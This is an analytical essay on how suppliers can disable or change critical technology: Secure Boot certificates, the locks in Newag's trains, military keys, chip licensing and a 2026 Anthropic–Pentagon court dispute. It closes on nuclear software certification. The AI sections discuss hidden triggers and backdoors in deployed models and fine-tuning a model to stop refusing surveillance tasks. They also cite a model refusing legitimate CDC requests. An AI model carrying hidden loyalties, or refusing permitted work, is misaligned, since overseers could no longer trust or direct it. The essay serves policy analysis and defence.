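The PCs did not need to stop working on these dates, because the firmware (the built-in software that starts a computer) generally ignores a certificate's end date and still accepts programs that Microsoft signed earlier. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC without the replacement certificates still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates. But it can no longer receive new protection for the start-up process, so it becomes less secure as attackers discover new flaws.

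A week after the first expiry, Kundu reported in *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired* that PC makers were sending out new firmware, but Dell was excluding machines whose support had ended before 2026 and HP was excluding PCs released in 2018 or earlier. The owners of those computers were in much the same position as Ukraine's pilots would be if American updates to their jamming pods stopped.

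Microsoft can still stop PCs from starting, regardless of when the certificates expire. Anyone who holds a key that can change the two lists could add the Windows start-up program to the forbidden list, and computers that received the change would not start.

Another set of certificates will expire on 17 May or 19 June 2027, depending on the version of Windows. They let a PC verify that it is talking to Microsoft's update servers. According to *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026), a PC without the replacements will keep working but lose access to Windows Update, including its security fixes. Most users who install monthly updates will receive the new certificates automatically. Owners of supported PCs who miss the deadline can download the necessary update separately.

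### The locks in Newag's trains

Researchers in Poland say they found locks deliberately built into Impuls trains, which the Polish manufacturer Newag makes and several regional operators run. For years, some of these trains failed to start, often after independent workshops had serviced them. One of these workshops, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), hired members of the security research group Dragon Sector to examine the software in the onboard computers.

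*Newag admits*, Woźniak's openly critical article about the company, describes several locking conditions that the researchers found. Some trains locked after standing still for 21 days, as they might during lengthy maintenance. Others locked when GPS placed them in certain areas, including independent workshops. Poland's national computer emergency response team judged the findings trustworthy.

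One train, 31WE-015, locks from 21 to 30 November and again from 21 to 31 December. A program would produce exactly this pattern if it tested the day and month separately and locked the train when the day was at least 21 and the month at least 11. The train would unlock on 1 December because the day is below 21, and on 1 January because the month is below 11. An independent workshop had been due to service the train in November 2021, so the programmer may have intended a single lock-out and written the test carelessly.

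The researchers unlocked other trains by changing values in the memory that stores settings. They did not change the software itself, because a modified version would have needed new safety approval before the train could legally carry passengers. So they could not repair 31WE-015, whose lock depended on the date. Military equipment that needs approval for every software change could have the same problem.

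Newag denies writing any locks. It said that its source code contained no such function, and suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. In *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), Newag says it cannot take responsibility for anomalies caused by unauthorised interference. It also accuses the researchers of endangering the public by explaining their methods, because other manufacturers' trains use the same controllers.

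However, Newag states in its copyright suit that the researchers installed no modified software. Woźniak thinks Newag conceded this for a legal reason. The European Union's Court of Justice has ruled that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, and may disable a function that stops the program working properly. If the researchers repaired nothing, Newag can argue that the ruling does not protect them. But the concession makes it harder to blame them for the locks.

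The first hearing took place on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to exclude the public. By March 2026 Newag had two undecided suits against SPS and members of Dragon Sector, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). Newag sought more than 6.4 million złotys in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk for harm to its reputation and other claims. Poland's competition authority had opened an inquiry into Newag's practices.

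The evidence that the locks existed is strong, but no court has decided who put them there. For years the operators had treated the stoppages as breakdowns. A buyer of police robots could look for similar locks by running the software in a simulator with dates spanning several years and locations across the whole country. This test would have exposed the calendar lock and the workshop lock, but not a lock triggered by a secret signal.

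### Military equipment that needs fresh keys

Armed forces use expiring keys mainly because the enemy captures equipment. GPS satellites broadcast an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one for the United States and approved allies. A receiver needs current keys to use the encrypted signal. Soldiers load the keys from a handheld device, and newer systems can also receive them by radio.

A military receiver whose keys have lapsed can often fall back on the open signal, so it still partly works. However, an enemy can jam or imitate the open signal more easily. An ally that lost its supply of American keys would still have navigation outside combat but might lose it in battle.

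Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment has no such fallback. A radar operator's equipment sends an encrypted challenge to an aircraft, whose transponder can answer correctly only if it has the same key. These keys usually change every day, so a captured transponder soon becomes useless. A friendly aircraft that missed the change can still fly, but its own side may mistake it for an enemy. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had probably failed. An expired key would leave a transponder just as unable to answer, though it was not the cause in this case.

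### Renewable licences for AI chips

Some researchers want to use expiry deliberately to control the chips that train and run large AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones, but an ordinary chip works for anyone once a smuggler has got it across the border. Under a scheme called offline licensing, it would stop unless its owner kept obtaining new licences:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number and installs the licensing body's public key.
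2. The licensing body signs a licence for that chip, which permits a certain amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature, and checks that it has not used the same licence before.
4. The chip counts down as it works, and slows or stops at zero until the owner loads another licence.

The owner can carry the licence to the chip on a memory stick, so the chip never has to contact a server. The chip also doesn't need a trustworthy clock, because it counts its own work.

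James Petrie argued in a 2024 paper that manufacturers could add a simple version of such licensing to existing chips through a firmware update, if the chips had certain common security features. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 had them. He acknowledged that someone with physical access could attack the hardware, but thought this might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He also thought manufacturers might benefit by being allowed to sell to customers that export rules would otherwise exclude.

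Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejects any such control. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building kill switches into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American design for encrypted telephones that gave the government a way to listen in. Researchers found flaws in that design. A few days before Reber's statement, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation.

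Nvidia loses sales when chips become harder to export or less attractive to foreign buyers, but its security objection is serious whatever its motives. A thief with the licensing key could keep smuggled chips running, and a flaw in the licence check might let an attacker stop legitimate ones. Supporters can reply that the check would be public, unlike a back door, and that Nvidia's chips already accept firmware that only Nvidia can sign. But the fact that one company already has much of this power doesn't show that a government should have it too.

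Members of both chambers of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require export-controlled chips to have a means of verifying their location, and would have officials study further mechanisms. As introduced, it would not make chips stop when a licence ran out. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, but does not cover chips that buyers already have. Both bills will lapse if they have not become law by 3 January 2027.

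### How quickly a fleet stops

Suppose a police force has 900 robots with 90-day licences. Each robot gets a new licence on the day the old one expires, and the expiry dates are evenly spread, so ten robots need renewal every day. If renewals stop, ten robots stop working each day. After t days, t/90 of the fleet is out of action, which is half by day 45 and all of it by day 90.

Renewing licences early is the easiest improvement. If each robot gets a new 90-day licence every 45 days, it always has between 45 and 90 days left. If renewals stop, no robot fails before day 45, half have failed by about day 68, and all have failed by day 90. The force gains 45 days to find another supplier or go to court.

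The table compares this with other arrangements. The last column covers a robot that an enemy captures on a random day, assuming the enemy can neither renew the licence nor defeat the check.

| Arrangement | Out of action on day 45 | On day 90 | Whole fleet stopped | Captured robot works for (average, longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day licence, renewed at expiry | 50% | 100% | Day 90 | 45 days, 90 days |
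| 90-day licence, renewed every 45 days | 0% | 100% | Day 90 | 68 days, 90 days |
| 360-day licence, renewed at expiry | 12.5% | 25% | Day 360 | 180 days, 360 days |
| 90-day licence, reserve stored in the robot | 0% | 0% | Day 180 | 135 days, 180 days |
| 90-day licence, reserve in a safe at the base | 0% | 0% | Day 180 | 45 days, 90 days |
| 90-day licence, second issuer still renewing | 0% | 0% | Never | 45 days, 90 days |

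A reserve licence is an extra licence, here also valid for 90 days, that the force keeps for emergencies. If the force stores it in the robot, it would keep the robot working for a captor as well as for the owner. Storing it in a safe at the base avoids this, unless the enemy captures the base or the people who can open the safe are the ones the licences were meant to restrain.

Adding a second issuer, so that either one can renew a licence, helps most against a refusal. If each issuer has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the other, the chance that both refuse is 0.25%. But a thief who wants to keep captured robots running can then bribe either issuer. If each has a 5% chance of giving in, again independently, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. A second issuer also gives no protection against a server failure if both use the same server, or against a minister's order to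 refuse if both answer to the same minister.

Requiring a quorum of signers protects less against a lapse than against a bad update, because a licence lapses if people do nothing. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three key holders can cause a lapse by not signing. A force could therefore require more signatures to change its robots' software than to renew a licence already in use.

The same licence term can be too short to protect a force from its supplier and too long to stop a coup. A foreign supplier that stopped renewing 90-day licences could cripple a force within weeks, long before the force could replace its robots. A parliament that stopped renewing them after a general had seized the fleet would still face 890 working robots a day later, and coups are often decided within days. With one-day licences, half the fleet would stop within 12 hours. But the force would then depend constantly on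 its licensing system, and a licensing outage as long as O2's would stop about 95% of the robots.

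## Whether an AI vendor can change or withdraw a model the military uses

An AI model may lack the kind of built-in lock that lets a supplier disable a machine by declining to renew its licence. Whether the vendor can still change or withdraw the model depends largely on whose computers run it. In 2026 that question came before two American courts, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, a risk to its supply chain.

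### Three ways of supplying a model

A vendor can host a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and receiving customers' requests over a network. ChatGPT works this way, which is why OpenAI could change it for everyone within two days in April 2025.

A vendor can install a copy of its model on a cloud that the government controls. Often a company such as Amazon runs the data centre under government security rules, and the model's vendor cannot access it. The vendor delivers the model file, and the cloud company and the government decide whether to run it.

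The vendor can instead give the military the model's weights to run on its own machines, as anyone can with an openly published model.

| | Hosted by the vendor | Installed on a government-controlled cloud | Weights handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can alter the model | The vendor, at any time | The vendor can offer a new version, but the government and the cloud company decide whether to install it | Whoever holds the file |
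| Who can disable it | The vendor | The government or the cloud company | Whoever holds the file |
| Who can withhold new versions | The vendor | The vendor, or either of the others by refusing approval | The vendor |

A military that has a model's weights can run it day to day without the vendor's control, but it also loses the vendor as a check. Its technicians can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, such as drawing up lists of protesters, without the vendor knowing.

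On a government cloud, the cloud company, rather than the vendor, can switch the model off, but the two may not be independent. Amazon's cloud business hosts Claude for government customers. Amazon and Google each own at least 10% of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence service, was storing vast numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

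Microsoft ran the servers, so it could close the Israeli unit's subscriptions without altering any Israeli equipment. It acted after journalists revealed how the unit was using its services. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's files.

The withdrawal was narrow, and Microsoft went on providing cybersecurity services to Israel. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its recordings elsewhere soon after the August story. A customer with some warning can copy its data to another cloud, but it can't copy a hosted AI model because it doesn't have the model file.

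The suspension of Claude Fable 5, a commercial Anthropic model, lasted about 18 days in June 2026. Customers who can use a model only on someone else's servers lose access for the whole suspension, whether the vendor chose it or a government demanded it.

### Two limits in a contract

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, did not depend on Anthropic's servers in this way. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

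For a long time, nobody at the Pentagon treated those limits as a danger. Its security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

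On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

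### The fear of a switch, and the answer

The Pentagon based its reasoning on a memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if the company felt the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

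Two Anthropic executives answered in declarations to the court:

- Anthropic only delivers the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model.
- The installed model is static, so it does not change or degrade by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one.
- The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before they approve it. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.
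- Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. A monitor in Claude Gov scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

These statements come from Anthropic, which most needed them to be true. But the government, which had access to the systems and every reason to find a hidden connection, offered no evidence of one. By the summer its lawyers had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation, and Lin took this as a concession that the fear had been unfounded. On the evidence before her, the Pentagon and the cloud providers together controlled updates to Claude Gov.

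### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code defines a supply chain risk as the danger of an adversary sabotaging a national security system, maliciously adding functions to it, or otherwise subverting it. She found that Anthropic did not meet that definition. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, as the government admitted.

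She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. A hearing might have cleared up the mistake about remote access.

Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warning. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the product he then called a risk. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and she stressed that it could choose any vendor it liked.

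### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge it separately in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April three judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed possible financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

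On 25 September the same three judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. The law covers sabotage, the malicious addition of functions and the theft of data by "any person", and then adds the words "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile saboteurs. On that view, "manipulate" should be read in light of the words before it, and does not cover a company that openly trains its product to decline certain tasks. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, and that its plain meaning includes training Claude to refuse tasks.

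Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. That fear concerns how Anthropic builds the model, so it would remain even if the company proved that it could not alter an installed copy.

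Under the majority's reading, nearly all developers of commercial language models "manipulate" their products, because they train most of these models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon must still find that the risk is significant and that no milder measure would be enough, but the majority left those judgements largely to Hegseth.

Katsas and Rao saw no conflict with Lin's ruling, because the statute she applied requires an adversary and the one they applied does not. They also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, while other federal agencies can still use Claude.

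On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Changes before delivery and changes after it

Michael's memo did not distinguish a vendor's power to change a model before delivery from its power to change it afterward, which are separate when the model is static. Anthropic has a great deal of control over Claude before delivery because it trains the model. According to the evidence in the California case, it could not change Claude after delivery.

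A model's trained behaviour can obstruct a government user. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and Lin found no sign of malice. But the agency needed the vendor's help, and a commander in the middle of an operation might not have time to ask for it.

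Ordinary refusals are easy to find in advance. If a new model refuses 1 in 100 legitimate planning requests, 300 test requests have a 95% chance of producing at least one refusal. Hidden behaviour is much harder to find, as the AuditBench experiments showed. Even without a remote connection, a static model can contain a hidden trigger that the developer trained in, which someone could set off from outside through a message the model reads. Nobody has produced evidence that Claude has such a trigger.

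Judge Lin relied partly on the Pentagon's own testing, which protects better against accidental refusals than against sabotage. The government argued before her that Anthropic might alter a future model "preemptively and surreptitiously" to suit its moral views, and a developer could do that. But the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can read. A replacement from another company could also have a secret loyalty.

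The Pentagon can still make a good case without accusing anyone of sabotage. If testers cannot see inside a model, they have to rely partly on the developer's good faith and its willingness to support the uses they need. Anthropic had announced that it objected to some uses that may be lawful. According to Michael, its leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. An Anthropic executive had also asked another contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a planner could reasonably wonder whether it would object to the next one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI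 Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon, calls this operational uncertainty. The democratic argument is at least as strong, because elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how the armed forces fight.

Anthropic's best reply is that a customer who distrusts a vendor can stop buying from it. The company never disputed the Pentagon's right to do that, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's work to another supplier. The supply chain label went further than ending purchases, and it could discourage other vendors from disclosing their models' weaknesses. Anthropic also did not act like a saboteur, who would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and said nothing. By the government's own argument, signing those terms on February 27 would not have removed the risk of secret changes to a future model.

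The evidence strongly favors Anthropic on the narrow question of a remote switch. Whether the Pentagon should be able to exclude a vendor because it disagrees with how that vendor trains its models is a legal and political question that more testing will not settle.

### If the new versions stop coming

Anthropic clearly could decline to deliver its next model, but that would not immediately change the copy the Pentagon already had. The effect would be closer to Ukraine's F-16 jamming pods losing updates than to a Starlink connection being cut.

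The model would become outdated because its training data would contain nothing about later events, though operators could give it recent documents. It would also become easier to attack. If researchers published one new attack on such models every month, and each yearly version resisted every attack known when its training ended, a force that installed each version promptly would be exposed to at most about 12 known attacks. After three years without a new version, it would be exposed to 36. Its own engineers could block some of them with filters, but they could not retrain the model unless they held the weights and had the skill to do it.

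The military could limit the damage from losing a model by changing vendors. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, and it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. That is quick compared with replacing a fighter jet's supply of spare parts. Changing vendors would take longer for a force that had fine-tuned one model on its own data for years, or had built weapons around it. Switching to a rival model on the same cloud would not help if the cloud company itself refused to provide service.

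### Limits that the vendor cannot enforce

The facts that protect the Pentagon from Anthropic also weaken Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Lin described the limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If officials had used it for mass surveillance of Americans, the company would probably have had to learn of it from a whistleblower or a newspaper, as Microsoft did. Anthropic could then have refused to supply new versions and gone to court, but it could not have stopped the installed copy.

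A vendor could have more power if it ran its own filter between the user and the model. OpenAI, which announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic, had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Whatever that layer can do, a filter that the vendor could tighten during an operation would be a stronger check on unlawful surveillance than a contract clause, but it would also be the switch that Michael feared.

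## How changes to nuclear weapon software are approved

When a program can affect a nuclear weapon, the US armed forces test what the supplier delivers and also have a second organisation examine it in detail, on the assumption that one of its programmers may be a saboteur. This work is part of nuclear surety, the US system of rules meant to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control.

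### The four standards

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards, which oblige the armed forces to take measures to prevent:

1. a nuclear explosion when a weapon is in an accident or a crew has to drop it in an emergency
2. anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders (prearming is a first, reversible step towards using it)
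3. anyone or anything from doing the same by mistake
4. unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon

The instruction defines "prevent" as making an event as unlikely as possible, and gives no guarantee that it will never happen.

The fourth standard required only "adequate security" until the Pentagon added the words about digital means in December 2024. *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, published by the Department of Defense, presented the change as a way to manage surety and cybersecurity together. Changes to the standards take effect only after the armed services have revised their own rules. The Air Force was rewriting its software manual in June 2025 and expected to publish it that year, according to its *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*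 (2025). In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the older edition, which is the one described here.

### Which software counts as critical

That manual, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), uses the term "critical signals" for the messages that authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon, confirm its target location, or make it safe again. Software is nuclear critical if it can start or alter one of these signals, or stop the message that makes the weapon safe.

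A program that only passes on an encrypted signal without being able to read it does not count as critical. But a harmless program that shares memory with a critical one gets the same scrutiny, because a fault in one could corrupt the other.

The manual also treats scripts, configuration files and data files as software if they affect how the weapon operates. An Air Force engineer therefore could not avoid scrutiny by classifying a change as data, the way CrowdStrike classified its content files.

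There are three levels of checking:

| | Who does it | Does it look for sabotage? | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) | An independent organisation | Yes | Software that starts, alters or validates a critical signal |
| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation | An independent organisation | No, it assumes that faults are accidental | Software that carries targeting data; much test equipment |
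| Regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change | The developer may do it | No | Changes to other software that exchanges data with critical software |

Software for planning aircraft missions is exempt from nuclear safety certification because an operator enters the target into the weapon system by hand. This exemption matters more as planners adopt AI, because the operator's decision is a weaker safeguard if they have come to rely on the software's recommendations.

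### One change, from proposal to aircraft

Suppose engineers want to update the program in a bomber that passes the crew's prearming command to a bomb.

The office that manages the bomber first submits an impact statement that traces every critical signal from the crew member's hand to the weapon and identifies those the update might affect. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center then writes a plan for the required certification work, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020).

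The manual recommends only three programming languages, Ada, C and C++, and requires source code that an outsider can understand and audit, even if a tool generated it. The program may not modify itself or contain unused code. The developers must also obtain their compiler without its maker learning that it will be used on a nuclear weapon, so that the maker can't prepare a special version for them.

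The NSCCA team belongs to a different company or government body from the developers, with separate managers and money. Other rules protect its independence:

- The developers may not hire a former member of the team for the same program for at least three years, or for the length of the last release cycle if that was longer.
- The team writes its own tests, including tests that look for sabotage, and never shows the developers its methods. Even its fault reports should not reveal which test found the fault.
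- It gets its tools from their original suppliers wherever possible, instead of copying the developers' installation.
- If something looks like deliberate sabotage, it reports directly to the Air Force Safety Center as well as to the office that manages the bomber.

The team must confirm that the software performs its authorised functions "and nothing else". As a last step, it makes its own build from the source code and compares it, bit for bit, with the file the developers delivered. Like other build comparisons, this would probably have exposed the altered Orion update but would miss a backdoor inserted by a compiler that both teams use. Secrecy about the compiler's purpose reduces that risk.

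The Safety Center then decides whether to certify the design as safe. Other officials check that the aircraft and weapon are compatible, approve the safety rules and publish the technical instructions. Then the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center signs a summary letter, and the item goes on the Master Nuclear Certification List. Units may use only certified items in nuclear operations. The Safety Center certifies the software as a whole, so developers can't put an unfinished release into service and fix it later.

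After approval, the file must reach the bomber unaltered. The manual allows radio transmission if encryption, signatures or similar methods protect the file. For write-once discs, the developer records everything in one session, closes the disc so nothing can be added, and compares it with the master using a different program from the one that wrote it. An early U.S. Air Force instruction, since replaced, provided for critical components in general to be carried by the Defense Courier Service and stored with tamper-detecting seals.

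Two certified people load the software if the loading involves a critical component. The computer must treat the load as failed until it receives confirmation of success, and it must report the result to the crew. It may run the program only after checking all of it. If it later detects an unauthorised change to the running code, it must stop all critical signals and return to a safe state.

The system also makes stopping easier than starting. A crew member can withdraw a command with a single action, but launch or release generally requires two separate confirmations. Under the manual, a software failure to pass on a launch command counts as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. An update that secretly disabled every weapon would therefore not break the manual's central safety rules, although the Pentagon's wider definition of surety does cover weapons becoming less effective.

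### Two-person integrity

Two-person integrity means that no one may be alone with a critical item or act alone on it, and that each of the two people present must be able to recognise a wrong act by the other. The US Air Force calls this the Two-Person Concept, and its purpose is to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" (Air Force Instruction 91-104, 2013, quoted in *The President and the Bomb*). The Air Force marks the places where the rule applies as no-lone zones. It has since moved these rules into its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020).

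Under the 2013 instruction, both people had to be certified as reliable, know the surety requirements of the task, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, have completed nuclear surety training, and have been assigned to the task. The instruction allowed exceptions in an emergency that immediately threatened people or the weapon, but a war exercise did not count as an emergency.

A second person who can't recognise a wrong act may make things worse. Suppose that one technician in 100 is a saboteur, and that an honest, competent partner notices sabotage 90% of the time. A technician working alone sabotages 1% of loads. With a competent pair, sabotage succeeds if exactly one is a saboteur and the other fails to notice, or if both are saboteurs:

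2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01² = 0.0021, or about 0.2%.

If neither person can recognise sabotage, the factor of 0.1 becomes 1 and the result is about 2%. The pair is then twice as dangerous as one person, because either of them could carry out the sabotage.

Technicians loading software at an aircraft can recognise the wrong disc, a skipped step or a warning that the load has failed, but they can't see a backdoor in a compiled program. The nuclear process therefore divides the work between analysts, who have months to study the source code and judge its contents, and technicians, who ensure that only the approved file reaches the weapon. Nobody can do the analysts' part properly for an AI model, because its weights are not readable in the way that code is. Requiring two technicians to load a model could still stop someone from swapping the file, but both might follow the procedure correctly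 and install a model with a hidden loyalty.

Sigma 14 is a category of secrets about ways to cause an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The Department of Defense bars anyone with access to these secrets from the two-person teams that may come near a weapon. A developer of military AI could adopt a similar rule, keeping researchers who design hidden triggers for tests away from the systems that sign and install models.

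### What certification costs, and a lapse

Certification can take years. The F-35A, the Air Force's version of the fighter, was certified to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb in October 2023, after what the F-35 programme office described as more than ten years of work by 16 government and industry bodies. The bomb, a rebuilt version of an older design, took nearly as long to develop, from the start of engineering work in 2012 to the first finished unit in November 2021.

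Most of that time and money went on hardware, flight tests and production, so neither case shows how long checking the software alone takes. The rule about hiring former analysts is some indication, because it allows for release cycles of more than three years.

The process also depends on people following it. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with cruise missiles that they believed carried dummy warheads, but six had real nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day. Nobody noticed the warheads were missing from storage until a crew at Barksdale found them, after about 36 hours without the required security.

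An Air Force investigation concluded that staff at both bases had become lax about the rules for handling weapons. The Air Force relieved four senior officers of command and withdrew one bomb wing's certification for its wartime mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Several teams should have checked the missiles, each of which had a small window that showed what it carried. Adding checks does little good if each team assumes the previous one did its job.

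Seven months later, the Pentagon disclosed that it had mistakenly sent parts for nuclear missile nose cones to Taiwan in place of helicopter batteries. The parts contained no nuclear material and had been in Taiwan for well over a year. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating without reporting it. The cheating is especially relevant to two-person integrity, which depends on certified people having the skills their certificates describe.

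These lapses did not lead to an explosion or, as far as is publicly known, to a sabotaged update. But the public might not learn of an attempted sabotage, so the record provides little evidence of how well the software analysis would catch a determined saboteur.

### The ordinary rule for autonomous weapons

Most weapons that use AI fall under a looser rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, and the contract wording that OpenAI published after its February 2026 deal with the Pentagon still cited that edition.

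The directive requires realistic testing of an autonomous weapon before armed forces use it. After the first operational tests, developers must test any further change to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. They rerun earlier software tests, automatically where possible, and look for operating states that the system could not enter before, each of which needs its own tests. These rules apply even if the change came from machine learning rather than an engineer's edit.

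Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A modified version of an approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent, and forces will want updates most often at those times.

Directive 3000.09 calls for designers to reduce the chance that an unauthorised person takes control, but its rule on changes does not require a separate organisation to rebuild the software and search it for sabotage. Repeating old tests is a good way to find accidental damage, but it is unlikely to reveal sabotage that activates only on a trigger missing from those tests.

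### Whether AI could go through the nuclear process

The most obvious obstacle to approving AI updates the way nuclear weapon software is approved is speed. The Navy's mine-hunting models and DevDroid's robots can change within weeks or even days. If a maker issued an update every three weeks and an independent analysis took a year, the maker would have issued about 17 newer versions by the time the analysts approved the first. The Air Force forbids continuous delivery, which means releasing software in small, frequent steps, for nuclear critical software because it would bypass the independent analysts.

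The number of machines is less of an obstacle, since one analysis covers every copy of a program. Even two-person loading looks feasible from staff numbers alone. Suppose that Ukraine's 15,000 ground robots each needed an update every three weeks, and that each update took two people an hour. That would take 520,000 hours of work a year, or about 290 full-time staff. But technicians would have to reach robots along a front line, where the risk of their being captured or bribed is greater than on a guarded air base. Analysts who can look for sabotage are much scarcer than technicians, and every maker's software would need some of them.

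The hardest problem is that nobody can analyse a neural network exhaustively, as analysts sometimes can with small pieces of conventional software. For one kind of memory-management program, the manual permits use in critical systems only if the developer tests every possible combination of addresses. With 65,536 addresses on each side, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, which take 72 minutes to test at a million a second. A camera image of only 10 by 10 black or white dots has 2^100 possible versions, and testing a recognition model on all of them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

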